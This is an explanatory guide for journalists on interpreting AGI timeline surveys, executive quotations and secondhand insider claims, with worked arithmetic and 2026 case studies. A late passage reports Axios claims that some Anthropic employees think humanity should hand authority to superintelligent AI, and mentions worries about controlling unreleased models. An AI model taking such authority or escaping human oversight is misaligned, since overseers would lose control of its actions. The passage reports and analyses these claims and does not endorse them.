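AI researchers gave different forecasts depending on how Grace and colleagues asked the question. Half the sample had to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of arriving, and their answers put a 50% chance at about 2040, 17 years ahead. The other half had to name the probability that it would arrive by a given year, and their answers reached 50% only in about 2057, 34 years ahead. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight. Earlier editions of the survey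 showed the same pattern, and nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate.

A question that asks for a year may also give respondents no way to answer "never". In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers when an AI would be able to feel and perceive. Those who gave probabilities put the median chance by 2100 at 70%, while those who gave years reached a 90% chance by then. Dreksler and colleagues think the lack of a "never" option may have made the second group's dates earlier. They found no significant difference between the two groups' median dates, so the missing option may mainly affect the dates given for high probabilities.

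### What the date assumes

To allow for the possibility that AGI never arrives, LEAP split its question in two. In its eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026), it first asked panellists for the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then for the year if it did. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming AGI arrives before then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, under the same assumption, gave a 50% chance that it arrives by 2047.

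Headlines usually print 2050 and leave out the "if". The institute's own heading does too, with "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", although the text below it restores the condition. To remove the condition, multiply each chance by 80%:

| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

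Overall, the experts give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so they think it more likely than not that AGI won't arrive by 2050. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057. The 50% point may come slightly earlier, because the experts' chances per year get smaller over time.

For superforecasters, the same step gives a 40% chance by 2047. To find the year by which they give AGI an even chance overall, we would need the year by which they put the conditional chance at 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

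This arithmetic would be exact for a single expert, but it is only approximate for a panel, because the 80% and the 50% are separate medians and may come from different people. Suppose that a panel has three experts:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Expert B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Expert C | 60% | 50% | 30% |
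| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the true median of the last column is 30%. Multiplying medians works when the experts rank in the same order on both questions. That is probably roughly true of LEAP, since people who doubt that AGI will come this century are likely to expect it late if it does come. Confirming this would require the individual answers, so "about 40%" and "the late 2050s" are safer than "40%" and "2057".

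LEAP's date is also a forecast of when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the first system meets the definition. Or the panel could vote too early, if an impressive product persuades its members before anyone has tested it on every occupation. Few of today's panellists will be voting in 2065, so a forecaster has to guess how a future panel would vote.

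The safety leaders' 2033 should be compared with the late 2050s rather than 2050, because the summit's question had no condition attached. The gap is then about 24 years instead of 17. The two surveys also define AGI differently. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and win a vote, which makes its date later and widens the gap. The summit's AGI has to do physical work, which narrows the gap, since several respondents said this made their dates later, one of them by one to three years. The choice of people therefore probably explains most of the gap, but nobody can say how much without asking both groups the same question.

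The other results from the eighth wave show how quickly a survey can become outdated. The institute asked what time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026 at 80% success on METR's software tasks. The median answer was 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panellists had expected slightly more progress than that, but over about eight months. For eight-hour tasks, the median answer was 2030 from experts and 2028 from superforecasters.

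Panellists also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% that it would be comparable to agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and 11% that it would rival the rise of humans. Among the 264 panellists who had answered the same question nine months earlier, both experts and superforecasters now expected a larger effect, and superforecasters had raised their estimates more.

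All of these answers predate METR's investigation of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to rewrite its forecasts in November. Nobody knows what LEAP's experts would say now, so a story that cites 2050 should say that the answers date from spring 2026. The relevant date is when people answered, which can be long before publication. Researchers answered the survey that produced the figure of 2047 two years before the figure appeared in a journal, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still calling that survey the most recent large one.

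### How the organisers combined the answers

LEAP's dates are medians. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the chance of the event rises over time, and then averaged the curves. Their date of 2047 is where the average curve reaches 50%. This isn't necessarily the median expert's date, though it is often called that. More or fewer than half of the researchers may have named an earlier year, and possibly none named 2047.

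The median and the average of the same forecasts can be quite different. Suppose five experts put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 80%, 30%, 10% and 5%. The median is 30%, but the average is 43% because the two highest forecasts pull it up. Both are valid summaries. The average uses everyone's answer, while the median limits the influence of a few extreme answers. But comparing one survey's average with another's median can make it look as if expert opinion has changed when it hasn't.

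In LEAP's usual method, a range such as 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. The two years are the medians of the 25% and 75% dates that individual experts gave, and they would look the same if everyone on the panel had given identical answers. Writing that "experts' forecasts range from 2039 to 2065" makes the range sound like a description of disagreement.

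In another LEAP question, panellists forecast the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. The typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was 9% to 28%, and the middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 9% to 30%. Combining the experts' own uncertainty with the disagreement between them widened the range to between about 7% and 35%. Across all the questions that allowed this comparison, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation to each source, so a story that gives only one of the first two ranges leaves out much of the uncertainty.

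### From the questionnaire to the summary

Even the people who run a survey can misreport it. In the summer of 2025, LEAP's organisers described to panellists slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write a prize-winning novel, do years of research in days or months, and outperform any freelance software engineer. The organisers asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what has happened by then. For the rapid scenario, the average answer was 23%.

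When the institute published the results on 10 November 2025, the paper said that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. It thus presented a forecast of how many people would vote for a scenario as the probability that the scenario would happen. A footnote described the question in a third way, as asking for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario.

The probability an expert gives rapid progress can differ from the share of panellists she expects to choose "rapid", which is what LEAP asks for. Two experts can therefore give the same answer even if one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does. Suppose the first gives it a 10% chance, and thinks 80% of panellists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 17% if it didn't. The average share she expects is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17%, or about 23%. The second gives it a 30% chance, and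 thinks 70% would choose "rapid" if it happened and 3% if it didn't, which also averages about 23%.

Readers on an online forum noticed the problem within days. One of the paper's authors at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, but agreed to add that the scenarios were only the "best matching" ones. After further argument, the institute changed the wording. By 2 December, both the paper and the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the corrected wording in a blog post that month. Copies of the original paper, with "23% chance", are still online.

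The organisers were sensible to ask about votes, because anyone can count votes and score the forecasts, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. But the question was easy to misread. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted answering as if it asked for the probability of rapid progress. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the data couldn't be corrected along with the sentence. The 23% isn't a reliable measure of how likely experts think rapid progress is, and a reporter who wants one should use a different question. The institute's researchers replied that the paper's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, which is fair, since this was one question among 18.

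The description of the slow scenario also had a problem. The original paper said that experts saw a 28% chance of AI levelling off close to its current abilities. But in the scenario that panellists read, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load the dishwasher in some homes. Several of the scenario's details were well beyond what AI could do in 2025. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option to choose, because this was the slowest of the three.

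In February 2026 another LEAP summary drew a complaint, for omitting forecasters' caveats. The institute had asked when AI would beat a score set by superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, and the institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of those who gave early dates had also argued that beating the score wouldn't mean much. Superforecasters had set it in 2024, on different questions. Many of the newer questions concern weather, sport or finance, where AI has a data advantage. And because the test's organisers try several AI systems every two weeks, one may eventually beat the score by luck.

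Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a reason to play down the milestone. The institute had also said in its post that the significance of beating the score was "debated", and superforecasters did give the earliest date. But the institute left out the reasons for the debate, which were in the full report, and without them "bullish" is misleading. An early date can mean that forecasters expect AI to improve quickly or that they think the test is easy to pass, and readers need the forecasters' written reasons to tell which.

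## Checking a quotation against what was said

Survey organisers usually publish their questions. A quotation from a single expert often reaches the public with nothing attached, so whoever repeats it has to recover the question and the rest of the answer. A sensible order of work is:

1. Find the recording or a transcript. If neither is public, compare several reporters' accounts, because each will have kept different parts.
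2. Read the question the speaker was answering and the sentences on either side of the quotation.
3. Note every hedge ("might", "I expect", "if") and any definition of AGI. If the speaker gave no definition, don't supply one.
4. Find out when the speaker said it, which may be long before publication.
5. Work out whether the speaker was giving a personal view or the organisation's.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a good case to practise on. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", and the line was in headlines the same day.

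### What Brockman told reporters

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes the briefing as closed, so outsiders have to piece the remarks together from published accounts. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes at length from the most useful one, by Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that future observers might see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with the line about the AGI era.

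Brockman did not say yes when asked about a formal declaration, but other accounts show that he had a definite opinion. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, takes a shorter version from the Washington Post, "I think we're there", along with a remark that he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves". If both versions quote the same sentence, the shorter one omits the words that mark it as personal.

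Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, quotes Brockman as saying "I think it might be about this model", another fragment that is hard to interpret without its context. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) includes what he said before it. Brockman was imagining people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was really created. He thought the answer would be about now, and that it might be this model. So "might" applies to the model, and he was more confident about the period.

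Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, adds that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. That helps explain why he talked about an era. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, similarly says that Brockman was making a historical claim, not announcing that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and that it had passed.

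"Not unreasonable to feel" means only that a belief is defensible. Brockman also said that he held the belief himself, so a reporter who quoted only that phrase would understate his view. But he was giving a personal view, and he doesn't define AGI or offer a test for it in any of these accounts.

OpenAI was more restrained in writing. The body of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses "AGI" only in the names of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on the company's forum, links the release to "helping ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". That phrase comes from OpenAI's mission statement and is years older than the model, though a reader could mistake it for a claim that Astra is AGI.

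The launch post also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs those tests, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human level on ARC-AGI-3. Information Age quotes a caveat from the foundation's write-up: "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When a company quotes an outside expert, it is worth looking up what else the expert has published about the result.

A longer record of Brockman's views appeared the next day in Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), which has a section on productivity and AGI. Although the interview is dated 4 September, Thompson recorded it before the announcement, so Brockman could not have been responding to the launch coverage. The transcript is "lightly edited for clarity", so the podcast version is a better source for his exact words.

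### What the headlines kept

Launch-day headlines varied. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) repeated the Axios headline on Fried's story. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* didn't mention AGI in their headlines.

| Story | What the headline kept | Who it credited | What it dropped |
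|---|---|---|---|
| Fried, Axios | "Welcome to the AGI era" | OpenAI | Brockman's name, and that the view was personal |
| Slashdot | The same line | OpenAI | The same |
| Franzen, VentureBeat | The same line | Nobody by name | The speaker and every hedge |
| Constantin, The Next Web | AGI "has arrived" | Brockman | That he left others to decide |
| Horne, Android Authority | "thinks AGI is here" | "one of its founders" | Brockman's name |
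| Forlini, Fortune | Nothing about AGI | – | The whole claim |
| 9to5Google | Nothing about AGI | – | The whole claim |
| Constellation Research | Nothing about AGI | – | The whole claim |

Siegler predicted that every headline would be that quote. In this small, unsystematic sample, three of the eight headlines used it, and one of those was a repost.

Android Authority's headline is the most accurate of those that mention AGI, because "thinks" marks the claim as an opinion and the headline attributes it to one person. Horne also points out in the article that Brockman did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf. Axios' headline is less accurate than its story. Fried wrote that Brockman "personally believes" OpenAI has reached AGI, but the headline attributes that view to OpenAI, and the page's summary line attributes it to unnamed "executives". People who saw only the headline or a link preview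 got a different claim from those who read the story.

"OpenAI's president says" is only one word longer than "OpenAI says", and it avoids implying that Brockman was making a formal declaration for the company. A reporter asked him whether he was, and he didn't say so. There is still a case for "OpenAI says", since Brockman is the company's president and co-founder, he was speaking at its official briefing, and journalists routinely attribute what an executive says on such occasions to the company.

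Reporters described OpenAI's position differently. Franzen wrote that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Constellation Research wrote that OpenAI was touting a leap that gets closer to AGI, and according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Astra Model*, the company describes Astra as a potential precursor to AGI. These accounts conflict, because a model can't be both a precursor to AGI and its arrival. A reader who finds such a disagreement should check the launch post, where OpenAI takes no position on the question.

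Three of the stories also supplied a definition of AGI. Franzen used the one in OpenAI's charter, and Constantin used the one on the company's website. Forlini paraphrased the charter but changed "most" economically valuable work to "all", a much higher bar. So the same remark would have given readers of each story a different idea of what Brockman thought Astra could do.

Reports can also put quotation marks around a paraphrase. Fortune's summary line quotes Brockman as calling Astra "the start of the AGI era". In Forlini's article, only "AGI era" is a quotation. The rest is Forlini's paraphrase, which says Brockman thought Astra's ability to use a computer could be considered the start of that era.

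By 7 September experts were responding to a stronger claim than any in Brockman's reported remarks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, "I'd be amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised a more telling objection, that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge Astra against. A reporter should read an expert the full quotation, including the hedges, before asking for a reaction.

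### What Altman had said two days earlier

Information Age quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". The quotation comes from an interview on the Sources podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September, two days before the launch. Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* lists "reaching AGI" among the subjects discussed.

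The quotation consists of two fragments joined by a reporter's "and", and Altman said more than the dismissal it includes. Taken alone, it suggests that he had lost interest in the idea and that Brockman contradicted him. But Siegler links to the same interview as evidence that Altman, like Brockman, was already inviting people to look back on this period as the moment AGI arrived. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) also reports that Altman said at a preview for VIP customers that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing". The published quotation has an ellipsis between those two remarks, so it also leaves out some of what was said.

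Altman could think, without contradiction, that the word "AGI" is useless and that the thing it used to refer to is close. A story that quotes only "irrelevant marketing term" would make him sound like a sceptic about AI progress, and one that quotes only "AGI-like" would leave out his doubts about the word.

### Old quotations and disowned ones

An accurate quotation can still mislead if it is old. On 3 October 2026, TechRadar published Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). The headline quotes Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, as saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Neither the headline nor the summary line gives a date for the remark.

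Chollet did say, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI. But his wording was less definite than the headline. He said "quite a few years" and then "probably" five to ten. He argued that OpenAI had led the top labs to stop publishing their research, and that excitement about language models had drawn effort away from everything else. The episode also included the announcement of a prize of more than a million dollars for new approaches to his test, so he was arguing for alternatives to language models.

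A quote-of-the-day column can fairly reuse old remarks, but a reader who saw the headline in October 2026 would probably take this one as a comment on OpenAI's current models. A month earlier, Chollet's foundation had said that Astra represented "meaningful progress towards generalisation". Chollet may still believe that OpenAI delayed AGI, since a company can slow a field down and later make progress in it, but a reporter would have to ask him. The remark compares the actual pace of research with what might have been. It isn't a timeline, though readers could easily misread "five to 10 years" as the time left until AGI.

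Writers use a much older line, attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, to show how badly experts predict AGI. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Two histories of the field, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* and Daniel Crevier's *AI*, cover the dispute.

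A denial made after a forecast has failed is weak evidence, because the speaker has an obvious reason to make it. The quotation isn't solid evidence either, because a magazine article isn't a recording. The fair wording is that *Life* quoted Minsky as saying this and that he disputed it. The article's author, Brad Darrach, also put the prediction to other researchers. Many thought it somewhat wishful, and a common alternative was 15 years, which also proved wrong. The article made "three to eight years" famous, but even by its account that was not the consensus in 1970.

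### Where exaggeration enters

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2014) is the best-known test of the common belief that journalists are to blame for exaggerated science stories. The researchers compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal papers they described and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, and looked for three kinds: advice to readers, claims of cause and effect based on correlations, and conclusions about people based on animal studies.

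| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The table can be used to estimate roughly how much of the exaggeration in news stories was already in the press releases. Suppose every release led to the same number of stories. For advice, 40% of the stories would follow an exaggerated release, and 58% of those would be exaggerated, which is 23% of all stories. The other 60% would follow a sound release, and 17% of those would be exaggerated, which is 10% of all stories. So about seven in ten of the exaggerated stories would follow an exaggerated release. The same calculation gives about seven in ten for cause and effect and more than eight in ten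 for animal studies.

Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, which suggests that press officers would lose little by being accurate.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may be easy to exaggerate, and press officers and journalists could have done so independently. The study also used the journal paper as the standard, so a claim that was already exaggerated in the paper would have counted as sound.

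That second limit matters more for AI. Many claims about AGI have no journal paper behind them, and the nearest equivalent is often a post by the company selling the model. Nobody can calculate from these figures what share of AGI stories are exaggerated, or how much of the exaggeration comes from the labs. The study does justify routinely checking the source's own material as well as the news story.

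In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI did not claim to have reached AGI. Brockman made that claim at the briefing, speaking for himself, and some headline writers then attributed it to the company. News coverage also contained at least one error that did not come from OpenAI's post. Forlini reported that Astra scored 100% on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to the post, Astra scored 100% on a different test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

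## Weighing secondhand reports of what lab staff believe

Several reporters heard Brockman speak, so anyone can compare their accounts. A secondhand report offers much less to check. The claim that "people inside the labs think AGI is close" usually comes without names, numbers or a definition of AGI, and whoever repeats it may not know what those people have seen. Such reports are still worth considering, because staff at AI companies have information that outsiders lack.

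### What insiders know, and what weakens their word

Employees can use models that the public can't. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them, a research version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Anyone who watched that model work knew more about the state of AI than an outsider testing the public version.

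Lab staff's early access to models helps most with near-term forecasts. Someone who has tried a model due out next spring can probably forecast 2027 better than an outsider, but may know little more than anyone else about 2035.

Insiders also disagree with one another. Some of Mills's more than two dozen sources thought that researchers could solve the problem of controlling the newest models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. Mills also wrote that internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. That may be the most useful sentence in the story for a reader interested in timelines, but it is easy to miss beneath a headline about models "too powerful to ever release".

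Insiders' opinions are weaker evidence than their access suggests. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to join an AI company, and those who stop expecting it have more reason to leave, so a lab would contain many believers even if AGI were decades away. Many employees also have money at stake. Colleagues watch the same demonstrations and hear each other's opinions every day, so their views tend to converge.

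The people who talk to journalists aren't typical either. An employee who thinks the world has two years to prepare has a much stronger reason to phone a columnist than one who expects AGI in 2045. Outsiders also usually can't inspect the evidence behind employees' views. Even METR, which Anthropic allowed to examine its internal data, had to publish its assessment with key parts redacted.

### "Person after person"

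In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein published a conversation with Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden White House's top adviser on AI. CJR's *Q&A* (2025) quotes Klein saying that "person after person", from AI labs and government, "has been coming to me saying: It's really about to happen". His sources expected AGI within two to three years.

Klein gave more detail than that line suggests. In the description of the New York Times episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he defines AGI as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. He says his sources were people who worked in AI labs, researchers who followed their work, and former White House officials. He also put one of these sources, Buchanan, on the record, and chose him partly because he had no connection to a lab.

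Klein's main concern was what to do about AGI. In the part of the conversation excerpted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Buchanan says that the Biden administration was laying a foundation for something that would not arrive while it was in office. Klein responds by complaining about how policy discussions go once someone has said that perhaps the most transformative technology in history is two or three years away. The figure of two or three years comes from Klein, and Buchanan's remark would also fit AGI arriving in 2040.

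The description also shows that many of Klein's sources had been calling him over the previous couple of months to convey the urgency. Buchanan, the guest from outside the labs, had also contacted Klein himself. Information from someone outside the labs isn't necessarily independent either, because an official may have learned about unreleased models from the companies that built them.

The episode's title makes a stronger claim than the episode itself. "The government knows" presents a forecast as a fact and attributes it to an institution, but Buchanan had left office by then. The description also gives two different timeframes, "just a couple of years" and "during President Trump's term", which runs until January 2029, almost four years after the episode. Neither deadline had passed by December 2026, so it is too early to score the forecast.

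Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came but thought Klein was far too certain that it was near. In the interview with CJR, the technology journalist Max Read argued that "AGI" has no widely accepted, measurable definition, and that the word makes people imagine a single moment when everybody agrees it has arrived. He conceded that people in the industry talk this way, but he thought journalists should keep some distance from the industry instead of adopting its terms, particularly when companies use those terms to raise money.

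Read's criticism is mostly about how journalists should write, and it leaves open whether Klein's sources were right. A columnist who dropped the word "AGI" would still have to decide what to make of a dozen informed people saying that something enormous is two years away. Read also wished that someone who believes in AI would explain why it will transform the world when cryptocurrency, despite similar promises, didn't. That is more relevant to judging the sources, because it raises the question of how often insiders are this excited about things that don't happen.

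### How much each extra insider adds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports a claim. It is the probability that someone would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false. Suppose 80% of a lab's engineers would say "AGI within three years" if it were coming by then, and 40% would say so even if it weren't. The ratio is 2. If 80% would say it either way, the ratio is 1, and the statement is not evidence either way, even if the speaker is sincere.

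To use the ratio, a listener converts their starting belief into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a percentage. A listener who gives the claim a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. One insider with a ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 4, which is 33%. Five independent insiders with the same ratio multiply the original odds by 2 five times, or by 32, which raises them to 32 to 4, or 89%.

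That multiplication is correct only if each insider adds separate evidence. If all five are enthusiastic because they saw the same internal demonstration, the listener has heard about one piece of evidence five times and should stop at 33%. Counting it five times is called double counting. Mixed cases fall in between:

| Separate pieces of evidence behind the five insiders | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
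| 1 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 to 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 to 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 to 4 | 89% |

The 33% figure may be slightly too low, because extra witnesses make it less likely that one excitable person misread the demonstration. But hearing about the demonstration from five witnesses can't be stronger evidence than seeing it in person. If seeing it would have a likelihood ratio of 3, no number of secondhand accounts should take the listener past 43%.

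It therefore helps to ask each insider what they saw that changed their mind, and who else saw it. If two people say they saw the same model on the same afternoon, their reports count roughly as one. The same caution applies to journalists. CJR lists three other prominent writers, Kevin Roose, Casey Newton and Joshua Rothman, who published similar calls to take AGI seriously at around the same time as Klein. Readers had no way of knowing how many sources the four writers shared, and could easily have counted them as four separate confirmations.

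Volunteers create another problem, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, and 60% of them believe AGI is near if it is, but only 20% do if it isn't. An employee picked at random is then three times as likely to say AGI is near if it is than if it isn't. But suppose the columnist hears only from believers who call him, and one believer in 40 does. He can expect 30 calls if AGI is near and 10 if it isn't. Ten calls would already feel like "person after person", so that phrase barely helps readers tell the two cases apart.

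### How "some employees" became Anthropic's view

The next case is about control, not dates, but it is a clear example of how a report about a few people turns into a claim about a company. On 25 November 2026, the day after the story about unreleased models, Axios published a second report, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. It concerned whether people should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. The description of who holds that view changes from one part of the page to another:

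| Part of the page | Whose view it is | What the view is |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the middle of the story | "Some employees" of Anthropic, according to people familiar with internal discussions | Humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems |
| The opening sentence | "A common view inside Anthropic", according to sources | Humanity should surrender some decision-making power |
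| The headline | "AI leaders", who "clash" over it | Surrendering human free will |
| The page title, used in link previews | An "Anthropic vision" | Surrendering human agency |

The middle sentence is the most careful version, but it is still vague. It describes a "consensus" among "some employees", which could mean twelve people or half the company. "People familiar with internal discussions" may not hold the view themselves, or even work at Anthropic. The sentence also combines a forecast (humanity will hand over authority) with a preference (it should), and an employee could easily expect the handover and dread it. In the same story, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the view extraordinarily common in AI safety circles but added that only some of those people think it is good. If Ball is right, the view isn't peculiar to Anthropic.

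Mills had firmer evidence about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because his remarks are public and dated:

- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and would be "ordering humans" around.
- In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He noted that their judgement could be derived from human values.
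- In February 2026 he told the New York Times that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
- That same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.

Only the remark to the Times is a plain recommendation. The others are a prediction, a possibility and a conditional. Mills also reported that Amodei had said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The page's summary line includes none of this and instead quotes the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box", from a several-year-old Anthropic product slide that became public through a lawsuit.

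Amodei replied on X the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He said the report blurred the difference between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, covered the reply for Axios, including his charge that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by the report, which "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length.

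Amodei and Axios could both be right about the main facts. Amodei denied holding a view that the headline and page title invited readers to attribute to him. Mills's central claim about Anthropic was that some employees hold a milder version of that view, and Amodei's denial doesn't contradict this. He also isn't the best source on what his staff think, since employees may not tell their chief executive everything. The distinction between governing and completing a task explains his remark to the Times reasonably well, because a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anyone. The distinction fits the economy in his essay less well, because AI systems there decide who gets what.

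Other outlets changed the claims again. Castro wrote that, according to Axios, some people at Anthropic believe AI "could eventually" take over decisions, which is weaker than "will" and "should". Raw Story made the previous day's Axios story more alarming. Within about five hours of that story's publication, the headline on Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) described staff as "secretly terrified" of models "too dangerous to release". Neither Axios' headline nor its page title contains either phrase.

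The story about control includes one claim about timing. Mills wrote that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning were convincing "insiders that superintelligence is imminent", but didn't say which insiders, how many, or what they meant by "imminent". Someone repeating this could easily shorten it to "Anthropic believes superintelligence is imminent". A fair summary would say that Axios attributed the belief to unnamed insiders and gave no number or date. For the story's main claim, it could say that people familiar with discussions at Anthropic told Axios that some employees hold the view.

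### Asking the staff directly

A survey of employees avoids several of these problems because everyone gets the same question and quiet employees can answer too. Anthropic ran one in August 2026 and asked the public mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) published the results in October in *The AI expectations gap*. Park's detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains how the two surveys differed.

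The staff survey was an internal company poll that ran from 9 to 12 August and received 1,334 responses, with every department represented. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August. It drew them from an online panel that people sign up for themselves, so the sample left out adults who don't use the internet. The researchers weighted the public's answers to match the population by age, sex, income and other characteristics, but did not weight the staff's. All the staff answered about 2030, while half the adults answered about 2027 instead.

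One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. It was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used it. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could do already. They disagreed about what would come next and about how much AI was helping them:

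| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could do four-fifths or more of the work they do now | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% for workers | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

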